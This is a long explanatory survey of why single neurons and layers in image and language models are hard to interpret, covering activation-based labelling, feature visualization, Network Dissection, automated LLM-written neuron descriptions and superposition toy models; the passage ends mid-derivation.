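# Why single neurons and layers of large neural networks are hard to interpret

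## What neurons and layers are, and what it means to give one a role

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many small computing units called neurons. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's results feed into the next. An automatic training process sets the numerical weights on the connections between neurons. Nobody decides what an individual neuron should do, so interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards. Some take the most obvious approach, which is to pick one neuron or one layer and ask what it is for.

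For several years, the prevailing view was that single neurons rarely have a clear role, at least in large language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that neurons matching one clean property of the input seemed rare in such models, and much of the field moved on to other units of analysis. In late 2026 researchers challenged that view, including some who had helped establish it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, predictable and open to concise description. Who is right depends a good deal on what it means for a neuron to have a role, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how these networks are built.

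### Neurons in image networks and in transformers

The simplest kind of neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is a single number called the neuron's activation. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. When the activation is large, researchers say the neuron fires.

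In an image network, a neuron's weights usually form a small filter, which the network applies at every position in the picture. For example, a filter might cover two neighbouring pixels, with a weight of −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Over an evenly lit wall, the two products cancel and the activation is zero. The activation is large where a dark pixel is to the left of a bright one, so this neuron detects dark-to-light edges. Real filters are bigger, and even one covering five by five pixels in three colours has 75 weights. In later layers, filters run over the activations of earlier neurons instead of pixels. Some are still easy to interpret. Elhage and colleagues cite neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves.

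Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, that is, a list of numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer takes the current vector as its input, computes an update and adds the update to it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

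h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream at any depth therefore equals the token's initial vector plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far.

The attention block moves information between token positions, so the vector at the word "it" can receive information from the noun that "it" refers to. The amount moved from one position to another depends on a comparison of their vectors. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block then processes each position separately. In a transformer, "neuron" means one hidden unit of an MLP block.

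Most recent open models use gated neurons, which are slightly more complicated than the simple kind. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed the popular version, SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists it as standard in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. For a single neuron, following the account of Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, the formula is

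a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the residual stream after rescaling, and g and u are two of the neuron's weight vectors. The dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", which measures how far x points along g or u. SiLU(z) equals z / (1 + e^−z), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative, with a shallow dip below zero in between. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is its output vector.

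Suppose that g·x is 3 and u·x is 2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7 times w. If u·x is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7 and the neuron subtracts 5.7 times w. If g·x is −3 and u·x is 2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about −0.3. After training, g, u and w are fixed and only x varies, so a neuron can only move the residual stream along one line, and its activation determines how far and which way. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both u and w leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. A strongly negative activation is therefore as meaningful as a strongly positive one, which is easy to forget when looking at lists of the inputs that give a neuron its highest activations.

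Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in much of the neuron research, has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, with 14,336 neurons in each MLP block and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 weights, so the neurons together account for about 5.6 billion of the model's roughly 8 billion weights. The largest model in the same family has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons, or about 6.7 million neurons. Every neuron produces a new activation at every token position, so a prompt of a thousand tokens yields about 459 million activations in the 8B model.

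### Directions and privileged bases

The 14,336 activations of one layer at one position also form a vector, and each neuron is one axis of that vector's space. A direction is any weighted combination of the axes, such as 0.6 times neuron 12 plus 0.8 times neuron 907. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weight is on one axis. The residual stream has directions too, and a neuron's g, u and w are three of them. Researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents, whether on one neuron or along a direction.

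Neurons are only a few among infinitely many directions, so there needs to be a reason to focus on them. The argument for doing so rests on the idea of a privileged basis, a set of axes that the network's own operations treat differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues explain the idea using the vectors that stand for words at the input of a model, which have no privileged basis. If all these vectors are rotated by the same arbitrary amount and the reverse rotation is built into the weights that come next, every coordinate changes but the model computes exactly what it did before. There is therefore no reason to expect any particular coordinate of these vectors to stand for something.

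This trick fails when a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. If a layer has two ReLU neurons whose sums are 3 and −1, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. If the axes are first turned 45 degrees clockwise, the same point has coordinates of about 2.8 and 1.4. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and turning the axes back gives 3 and −1. The result therefore depends on which axes ReLU acts on. The gate and the multiplication in a SwiGLU neuron also operate one neuron at a time, so the architecture singles out the neuron axes in the same way. This only makes neurons candidates for meaningful units. Elhage and colleagues stress that features often fail to line up with neurons even in such architectures, and that a privileged basis is only the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

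There is some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components in Llama-3.1-8B that preserves subject-verb agreement, so that the model still prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents" when all other components are fixed at their average values. The sets were about 100 times smaller when they chose among neuron activations than when they chose among the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which is the 4,096-number sum of every neuron's a × w. They hypothesize that the gap arises because the nonlinearity singles out the axes of the activations but not those of the output, though the experiment measures only the gap and doesn't test this explanation.

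The residual stream is the standard example of a space without a privileged basis, because every block takes from it and adds to it through matrices that could absorb a rotation. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which should hardly happen if the axes were arbitrary. Rotating the trained model's stream barely affected its performance, and models they trained with random rotations built in did just as well. A transformer therefore does not need special axes there, even if training tends to produce them. They tentatively attributed these axes to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, because it rescales the adjustment to each weight separately.

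### Why the designers do not know the roles

The people who build a model cannot look up what its parts do. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that both the hardware and the algorithm are well understood, and that the difficulty lies in the billions of parameters that training tunes automatically. Designers choose the architecture, such as the number of layers, their width and the formula for a neuron. They also choose the training data and the objective, which for a language model is at first to predict the next token.

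The weights start out random. The training program runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and calculates for every weight whether a small increase or a small decrease would reduce the error. It then nudges all the weights accordingly and repeats the process with more text. This procedure is called gradient descent, and neither a person nor any part of the program assigns a task to a neuron during it. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

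A neuron's role can't be inferred from its position in the layer either. Swapping two neurons within a layer, each with its three weight vectors, only changes the order in which the block adds up the same terms, so neuron 2,760 could just as well have been neuron 5. The architecture itself was chosen partly by trial and error. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* describes the theoretical reasons for the success of gated neurons as poorly understood.

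Anyone can print out every weight and activation of a model with public weights. The challenge is working out what those values represent, as *Visualizing Weights* observes of image networks.

### Three claims that "this neuron is for X" can make

The word "role" covers three claims, which researchers have not always distinguished. The first is that X makes the neuron fire. To support this, researchers run many inputs through the model and check whether the activation is strong on those that contain X. The second is that what the neuron adds to the residual stream pushes later computation towards X. The evidence for this comes from the output vector w and the sign of the activation, for example from the words that the addition makes more likely. The third is that the model's behaviour on X depends on the neuron. Testing this requires an intervention, usually an ablation. Researchers switch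 the neuron off, or replace its activation with an average, and see whether the model's output on X changes.

These claims need separate evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns the password cracker John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what makes this neuron fire does not mention John, so it gives readers some idea of when the neuron is active but not of what it contributes. The neuron adds "John" through negative activations, by subtracting its output vector, so a search confined to the highest positive activations would miss the relevant inputs. The contribution also doesn't prove that the model needs this neuron to answer "John". Shone and Dunlap found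 that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

A neuron can even subtract the same direction that it detects. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if it adds more of the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron if it subtracts that direction. A depletion neuron for the word "review" fires when "review" seems likely to come next, and then makes the model less likely to predict it. In all 12 models, enrichment was more typical of the early and middle layers, while the later layers tended towards depletion. Labelling such a late neuron "review" based on its activations would correctly describe when it fires but would be badly misleading about its effect.

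Ablation can also mislead. If switching off a neuron makes the model's answers about X worse, the neuron may still have no special connection with X, because the ablation might make all its other answers worse too. A convincing test needs a comparison with inputs unrelated to X.

Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard that combines several kinds of evidence. They would accept that a neuron corresponds to the concept of blue if its activation is large whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and if changing the activation shifts the output towards or away from blue things. That seems a sensible standard for a complete label, but many neurons don't meet it. Their activation isn't close to zero for everything outside one concept, because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that look unrelated.

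The same questions apply to a whole layer, except that instead of asking what makes it fire, researchers ask whether X is present in the activations there. They commonly test this with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict X from those activations. But the residual stream carries earlier layers' output forward, so a probe may find X at layer 20 because layer 3 put it there, even if layer 20 added nothing about X. To learn what a layer adds, researchers have to examine its own update separately from the running total. To learn whether the model's behaviour depends on the layer, they have to intervene, for instance by leaving its update out, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, probing does not in general provide causal evidence.

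Giving a component a role also requires specifying the behaviour. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage without naming the language. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, Claude named García Márquez. They then replaced Claude's internal representation of Spanish with that of French, and the answer became Victor Hugo. But when they made the same replacement and asked Claude to continue the passage, it continued in good Spanish. The representation of Spanish was present during both tasks, but only the choice of author depended on it.

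## Labelling a neuron by what makes it fire

Researchers usually begin by asking what makes a neuron fire, because they can test an answer just by running the model and recording activations. They collect the inputs on which the neuron is most active, work out what those inputs have in common, and label the neuron accordingly, for example "curves" or "days of the week". At first they did all of this by eye. Later they found ways to score the labels, and many labels that had looked convincing turned out to be wrong or incomplete.

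### Top-activating examples

The basic method is to run a large collection of images or texts through the model and sort them by one neuron's activation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote this as

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all images x in a test set

where φ(x) is the vector of one layer's activations on image x, and eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The expression in angle brackets is therefore just the activation of neuron i. In practice researchers look at the top ten or twenty inputs, not only the very top one. In a language model the neuron has a separate activation at every token, so they keep short excerpts and highlight the tokens on which it fired.

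Several well-known discoveries came from looking at neurons this way. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network on about ten million unlabelled images from YouTube and found a neuron that responded to cats' faces. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers inspecting language networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found that one neuron in a network trained on Amazon reviews, the "sentiment neuron", tracked whether a review was positive or negative. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues examined CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found a neuron that responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

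Researchers reported these neurons because they were striking, so we can't infer from them how common such neurons are. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) came closer to measuring this. Crowd workers described what the units of two image networks responded to, and about 60% of the units in each layer passed the study's quality threshold. One of the networks was trained only to recognize scenes, such as bedrooms, but many units in its later layers responded to particular objects.

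### Feature visualization

Sorting a collection can only turn up inputs that are already in it. Feature visualization instead constructs an image that makes the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The objective is

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)], over all possible images x

where a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step, in the same way that training adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed while the input changes, and the program increases its objective instead of reducing an error, so the procedure is known as gradient ascent.

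The filter from the previous section has a weight of −1 on the left pixel and +1 on the right. If we leave out the penalty and start with random brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.6, the activation is 0.2. Darkening the left pixel and brightening the right one both raise it. After four steps of 0.1, the program has drawn a dark-to-light edge, with the pixels at 0 and 1 and the activation at its maximum of 1. With deeper neurons, the result can be a recognizable texture or part of an object, but interpreting it often takes some imagination. The method doesn't transfer directly to text, because a token such as "cat" can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers who study language models have relied mostly on real excerpts.

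A single optimized image also poorly summarizes a neuron that responds to several things, such as one that fires for both cats and cars. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes neurons for which the optimization kept producing the same hybrid image wherever it started. One such image combined a yellow dog with a bathtub.

### Network Dissection and the rotation test

With both methods, a person still has to look at the images and name what they show. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced that step with a measurement. They assembled a set of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels were outlines that separated, for example, the pixels of a lamp from those of the wall behind it.

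Since an image network applies a neuron's filter at every position, each neuron produces a map of activations for each picture. For every neuron, the program finds the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. It enlarges each map to the size of the picture, marks the area above the threshold, and compares this area with the labelled area for each concept. The score for a neuron and a concept is the intersection over union,

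IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of the areas)

with both counts summed over the dataset. Suppose that a neuron's marked areas cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and 200 pixels are in both. The score is then 200 / 2,300, or about 0.09. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04, so this neuron would count as a lamp detector even though 80% of its area is outside any lamp. The bar is lenient, but they report that moving it changed the number of detectors without changing which networks had more of them.

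In a network that had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, 81 of the 256 neurons in the last filter layer counted as object detectors, together covering 40 different objects. Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels in a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that was trained on scenes. They asked crowd workers whether a phrase described most of the image patches that fired a neuron. In the last filter layer, 194 of the 256 neurons had a human-written label that other people agreed with. For those neurons, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because the concept list had few words for the simple patterns that first-layer neurons respond to.

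The method's main weakness is that a neuron that responds perfectly to a concept missing from the list gets a low score. An update from some of the same researchers, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), used a second network to outline the concepts. This removes the need for hand-labelled images, but the second network is also limited to a fixed list of concepts.

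Researchers disagreed early on about whether such matches were specific to neurons. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ in their formula with a random direction v, which mixes all the neurons of a layer, and looked at the images for which ⟨φ(x), v⟩ was highest. They did this for a network that recognized handwritten digits and for AlexNet. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a single neuron. One random direction in the digit network, for instance, gave high values for digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neurons were no better than a random set of axes for inspecting what a layer represents.

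Bau and colleagues tested this conclusion by multiplying the 256 activations of AlexNet's last filter layer by a random rotation matrix, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 neurons. If the network's next stage reversed the rotation, the network would give exactly the same answers as before. The rotated axes matched 80% fewer different concepts than the neurons did, whereas they should have matched about as many if concepts matched most directions equally well. With smaller rotations, the number fell less.

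These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether a handful of images at the extreme end of a direction had something in common. A direction can pass that test even if most other images with the same property leave it inactive. Bau and colleagues counted matches over the whole dataset, so a lamp detector's score fell whenever the neuron failed to fire on a lamp or fired on a patch without one. Their test is more demanding, and it gives good evidence that the neurons of that network were special directions. But it measured only matches to a fixed list of concepts, in an image classifier with a 2012 design. Bau and colleagues also found far fewer detectors when they trained the same network with batch normalization, a widely used technique that rescales activations during training. The advantage of single neurons therefore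 depends on how the network is built and trained.

### Using one language model to describe another's neurons

A list of 1,197 concepts is too short for language, in which a neuron might respond to legal disclaimers or to the second half of a simile. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, avoided a fixed list by having GPT-4 write the labels. They applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 first reads excerpts that show where a neuron fired and how strongly, and writes a short description. It then receives only that description together with some excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the real ones a:

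r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

where p̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means that they are no help.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "We flew to Paris yesterday" are 0, 0, 0, 9 and 1. From the description "capital cities", the second step might predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which scores 0.99. From "travel", it might predict 0, 10, 0, 10 and 0, and the wrong prediction on "flew" lowers the score to 0.58. A description can also score well even though it is too broad. If the neuron fires on "Paris" but on no other capital, "capital cities" still scores 0.99 on this sentence.

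OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Scores were lower for neurons in larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them, and when a more capable model wrote the descriptions.

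A low score can have several causes, so these numbers don't show that about 99.7% of the neurons have no clear role. The neuron may respond to many things, or to one thing that people have no word for. GPT-4 may also have missed a simple pattern, or described it correctly and then made poor predictions from its own description. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote for the same purpose, which suggests that at least some of the failures were GPT-4's. Later labelling systems still score a description by the predictions made from it.

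### Labels that change with the dataset

A label can also depend on which texts researchers happened to search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual units of BERT, a language model from Google. For unit 221, the top sentences in a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described historical events. In sentences from novels, they described someone pulling an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who searched only one of these sources would have found a clear pattern and labelled the unit with confidence.

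To see how general this was, two annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences, without knowing which lists were top activations and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activation lists for single units and only 14% of the lists of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the top-activation lists for random directions. Across the study's four datasets, a unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

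Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences that lie furthest along any direction in one dataset are likely to resemble each other. This may also explain why the random directions of Szegedy and colleagues looked meaningful. Some patterns may still be real, because Bolukbasi and colleagues also found words that became steadily more or less common along a unit's axis in more than one dataset.

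But the study has less bearing on neurons than its wording suggests. It uses "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of BERT's final-layer output vector, not the hidden units of an MLP block. That vector is part of the residual stream, where there is no strong reason to expect single coordinates to be easier to interpret than random directions. The warning about narrow datasets still applies to MLP neurons, since a search of Quora questions can't reveal what a neuron does in computer code.

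The obvious remedy is to search more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and checked that the top examples for each neuron it listed came from at least two of them. It also focused on neurons that promote one particular next token, which are more likely to behave consistently. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still mislead researchers if its highest activations occurred in only one kind of text.

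### Labels that fail on new sentences

Bills and colleagues scored their descriptions on a small sample of text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the descriptions on other text. They reported about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and drew 300 of them at random. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 write new sentences containing words or phrases that fit it. They also searched a large corpus for phrases on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them.

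Even these top-scoring descriptions were often wrong. Of the phrases that fit a description, 64% made the neuron fire, and 50% of the phrases that made the neuron fire fit the description. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The descriptions were still informative, with an F1 score (a measure that combines the two percentages) of 0.56, compared with zero when they were paired with random neurons. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, which is strict for labels based on a neuron's strongest activations, so some of the errors may be faint responses.

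A neuron's description can score highly and still be wrong. The original score used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Few excerpts contain "2001", so the five random ones almost certainly won't, and nothing in the sample reveals the mistake. The description can get a perfect score although half of it is wrong. Among the 300 neurons, the original score did not predict accuracy on the new sentences (the correlation was −0.1). However, all of those scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

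In the second part of their study, Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons affected the behaviour that their labels suggested. GPT-2 XL can complete a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is". If some neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they had for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers made such swaps in tasks involving numbers, verb tense and places. On most of the tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words did much better, but it took hundreds of them, and no swap of a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. This was a severe test for a single neuron, which might contribute to an answer without being able to change it alone. Still, the results show that a description of what makes a neuron fire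 is a poor guide to which neurons to edit.

Since then, some researchers have stopped trying to fit each neuron to one description. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a broad first description from a neuron's top examples, drawn from chat logs and web pages. The model splits this description into separate conditions, such as "fires on the # sign in comments", and a clustering program groups the ones with similar meanings. The model then rewrites the description for each group up to five times, using the correlation score as feedback. They tested this on 200 neurons in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The rewriting raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer. The neurons in Llama had about five meanings each by this method, and those in the other two models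 had between two and three.

The gain is consistent but modest, and it is measured against the same system without the rewriting step. Liu and colleagues also chose the neurons that fired most often, which may not be typical of the thousands in a layer. The method may also overcount meanings. One Llama neuron is given three supposedly separate meanings: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns linked to notable institutions, and towns and cities anywhere in the world. Each of these is arguably a special case of the next, so the neuron looks more like an imprecise detector of place names than a detector of three unrelated things. The process can also lose information. The first draft for another neuron began with words about calculation, but none of the six final descriptions mentions it. The score is still a correlation on held-out excerpts, so it doesn't show whether the new descriptions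 would hold up on sentences written specifically to test them.

Other researchers have changed how they select neurons so that the choice reflects their effect on the output. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, first used an existing method that looks only at activity to find neurons specific to one programming language in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the supposed Java neurons should have damaged the model's Java. Instead the share of Java problems that it solved within three attempts rose from 49.4% to 51.5%. Switching off the supposed Python neurons lowered its Python score by 8% but its JavaScript score by 36%. They then scored each neuron n for each language by

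average of |aₙ| × |∂L/∂aₙ|

where aₙ is the activation and L is the model's prediction error on code in that language. The second factor is the rate at which the error changes with a small change in the activation, so a neuron that fires a lot without affecting the prediction gets a low score. When they switched off the neurons with high scores for one language, performance fell sharply in that language and changed little in the others. Their neurons include units in the attention blocks as well as the MLP blocks, and they tested large sets, so the result doesn't establish what any single neuron does.

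### Misleading feature visualizations

Feature visualization can mislead because the images it produces look nothing like the photographs a network normally receives. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this difference to build networks with false visualizations. They took two units in the last layer of InceptionV1, one that responds to feathers and one that responds to doughnuts. They trained a small classifier to tell photographs from images being optimized, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time. They then built a new unit that copies the feather unit when the classifier detects a photograph and the doughnut unit otherwise. On photographs the new unit responds to feathers, but its visualization shows a doughnut. Doing this for the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

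Such a circuit is unlikely to occur in an ordinary network, but Geirhos and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem in an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualized the units of the last layer, each of which stands for a known class such as "cat", and fed the resulting images back into the network. If the image for "cat" showed the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations resembled those for cat photographs only about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. A difference in the earliest layers would not be a concern, since even a drawing and a photograph of a cat differ in fine texture. A difference in the middle layers is harder to dismiss because units there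 are supposed to respond to parts of objects. They tested only one network and one visualization method, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well these visualizations can predict a unit's activation. Suppose you know which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and you know both values. If you guess the midpoint for any other image, you will be off by at most half the range. With a lowest value of 0 and a highest of 10, you would always guess 5 and never be off by more than 5. They proved that no method of using the visualizations can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any such unit, there is another with the same two extreme images for which the method does at least that badly. This result describes the worst case, and real neurons may be much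 easier to predict, but researchers can't learn that from the visualizations themselves.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to come up with hypotheses and other evidence, including real examples, to confirm them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that people predicted a unit's response more accurately after seeing real images than after seeing optimized ones, in every model for which they compared the two. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that transformer units became significantly easier to interpret when people saw the most active patch and the class label along with the whole image.

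### Larger vision models are no easier to read

Larger models might have clearer neurons, since they have more neurons to represent things with. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with more than 130,000 responses from crowd workers about 767 units in nine image models. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. Random guessing would be right half the time. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

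When people were guided by real images, they were right about 80% of the time for all nine models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two images they chose between had the most extreme activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues used images with less extreme activations, accuracy fell sharply. People evidently learn from top examples what a unit does at its peak, but much less about the rest of its range. The largest of these models is tiny by 2026 standards, so the study doesn't rule out that much larger models are easier to interpret.

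More recent work on vision transformers hasn't found such a benefit either. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about six of these models. Four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from very large image collections, and two were ordinary classifiers. The foundation models were consistently harder to interpret than classifiers of the same size, and a model's interpretability score did not correlate with its performance on other tasks. The study tested features extracted by a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features), so it is only indirect evidence about neurons. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people rated 640 examples per layer without knowing whether they were looking at extracted features or raw neurons, and found the features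 more interpretable in every layer.

Some neurons in vision transformers are nonetheless easy to label. *ReMem* (2025) visualized the neurons in several MLP blocks that most affected the output, and found specific objects in the top blocks but rarely in the bottom ones. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) tested a version of CLIP on simple shapes and found a group of neurons that responded selectively to particular features. Most of the other neurons showed no clear preference, but the paper notes that the test images may not have included what they respond to, just as a concept could be missing from the list that Bau and colleagues used.

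Newer labelling methods try to get around such gaps. *LINE* (2026) has a language model propose a label for a vision neuron and revise it over several rounds, without extra training. The units it labels in transformers, however, are outputs of the encoder or a normalization layer, not hidden units of an MLP block. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives the labelling model contrasting images alongside the ones that activate a unit. For example, if the images that activate a unit most strongly all show a dog on grass, a dog-free image of grass that doesn't activate it helps rule out "grass" as the label.

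## Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

Some neurons are hard to label because the inputs that make them fire seem to have nothing in common. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) examined neurons near the end of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Neuron 1929 fired most strongly for lipstick and wild boars, and another neuron for shaggy dogs and mazes. In a small language model, one neuron fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Other neurons respond to a single kind of feature. In the same layer of ResNet-50, one responded to lines and another to the structure of coral.

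How mixed a neuron looks depends partly on who describes it. Dreyer and colleagues saw white spots in the top images for neuron 1506, either on dark round objects or on birds' wings, which would make it nearly a white-spot detector. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) lists clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds for the same neuron.

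It is harder to find such a link between lipstick and boars, and Dreyer and colleagues found that the two activate neuron 1929 through different patterns of input from the layer below. For each of the 100 images that activated the neuron most, they estimated how much every neuron in that layer had contributed. A program then sorted the images into two groups by these contributions, and the lipsticks and boars fell into different groups. This suggests that the neuron combines separate detectors instead of responding to some subtle property that all the pictures share. However, the program makes two groups even for a neuron with a single meaning, so the split is informative only because it matches a visible difference in subject.

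### Storing more features than neurons

The best-known explanation for polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them along directions that overlap slightly. If a layer of 100 neurons represents 1,000 features, and each feature involves at least one neuron, then the average neuron takes part in at least ten features.

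Elhage and colleagues tested whether training can produce such an arrangement, using toy models small enough to inspect completely. They made up the data, so they knew what the features were. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the n values into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to restore them:

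h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ that stores feature i, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, which gives one readout per feature. The bias b adds a fixed number to each readout before the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimize

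L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over all features and inputs

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a weight that the researchers chose.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The model can use its one number for feature 1 and drop feature 2, or it can store both as h = x₁ − x₂. If it stores both, and feature 1 is 0.8 and feature 2 is zero, the readouts are 0.8 and −0.8, which ReLU turns into the correct values, 0.8 and 0. But if both features are 0.8, they cancel out and the model outputs zero for each.

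Sharing therefore causes errors only when both features are active. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and give feature 1 an importance of 1 and feature 2 an importance of I. Without a bias, the average loss is

I × p / 3 if the model drops feature 2

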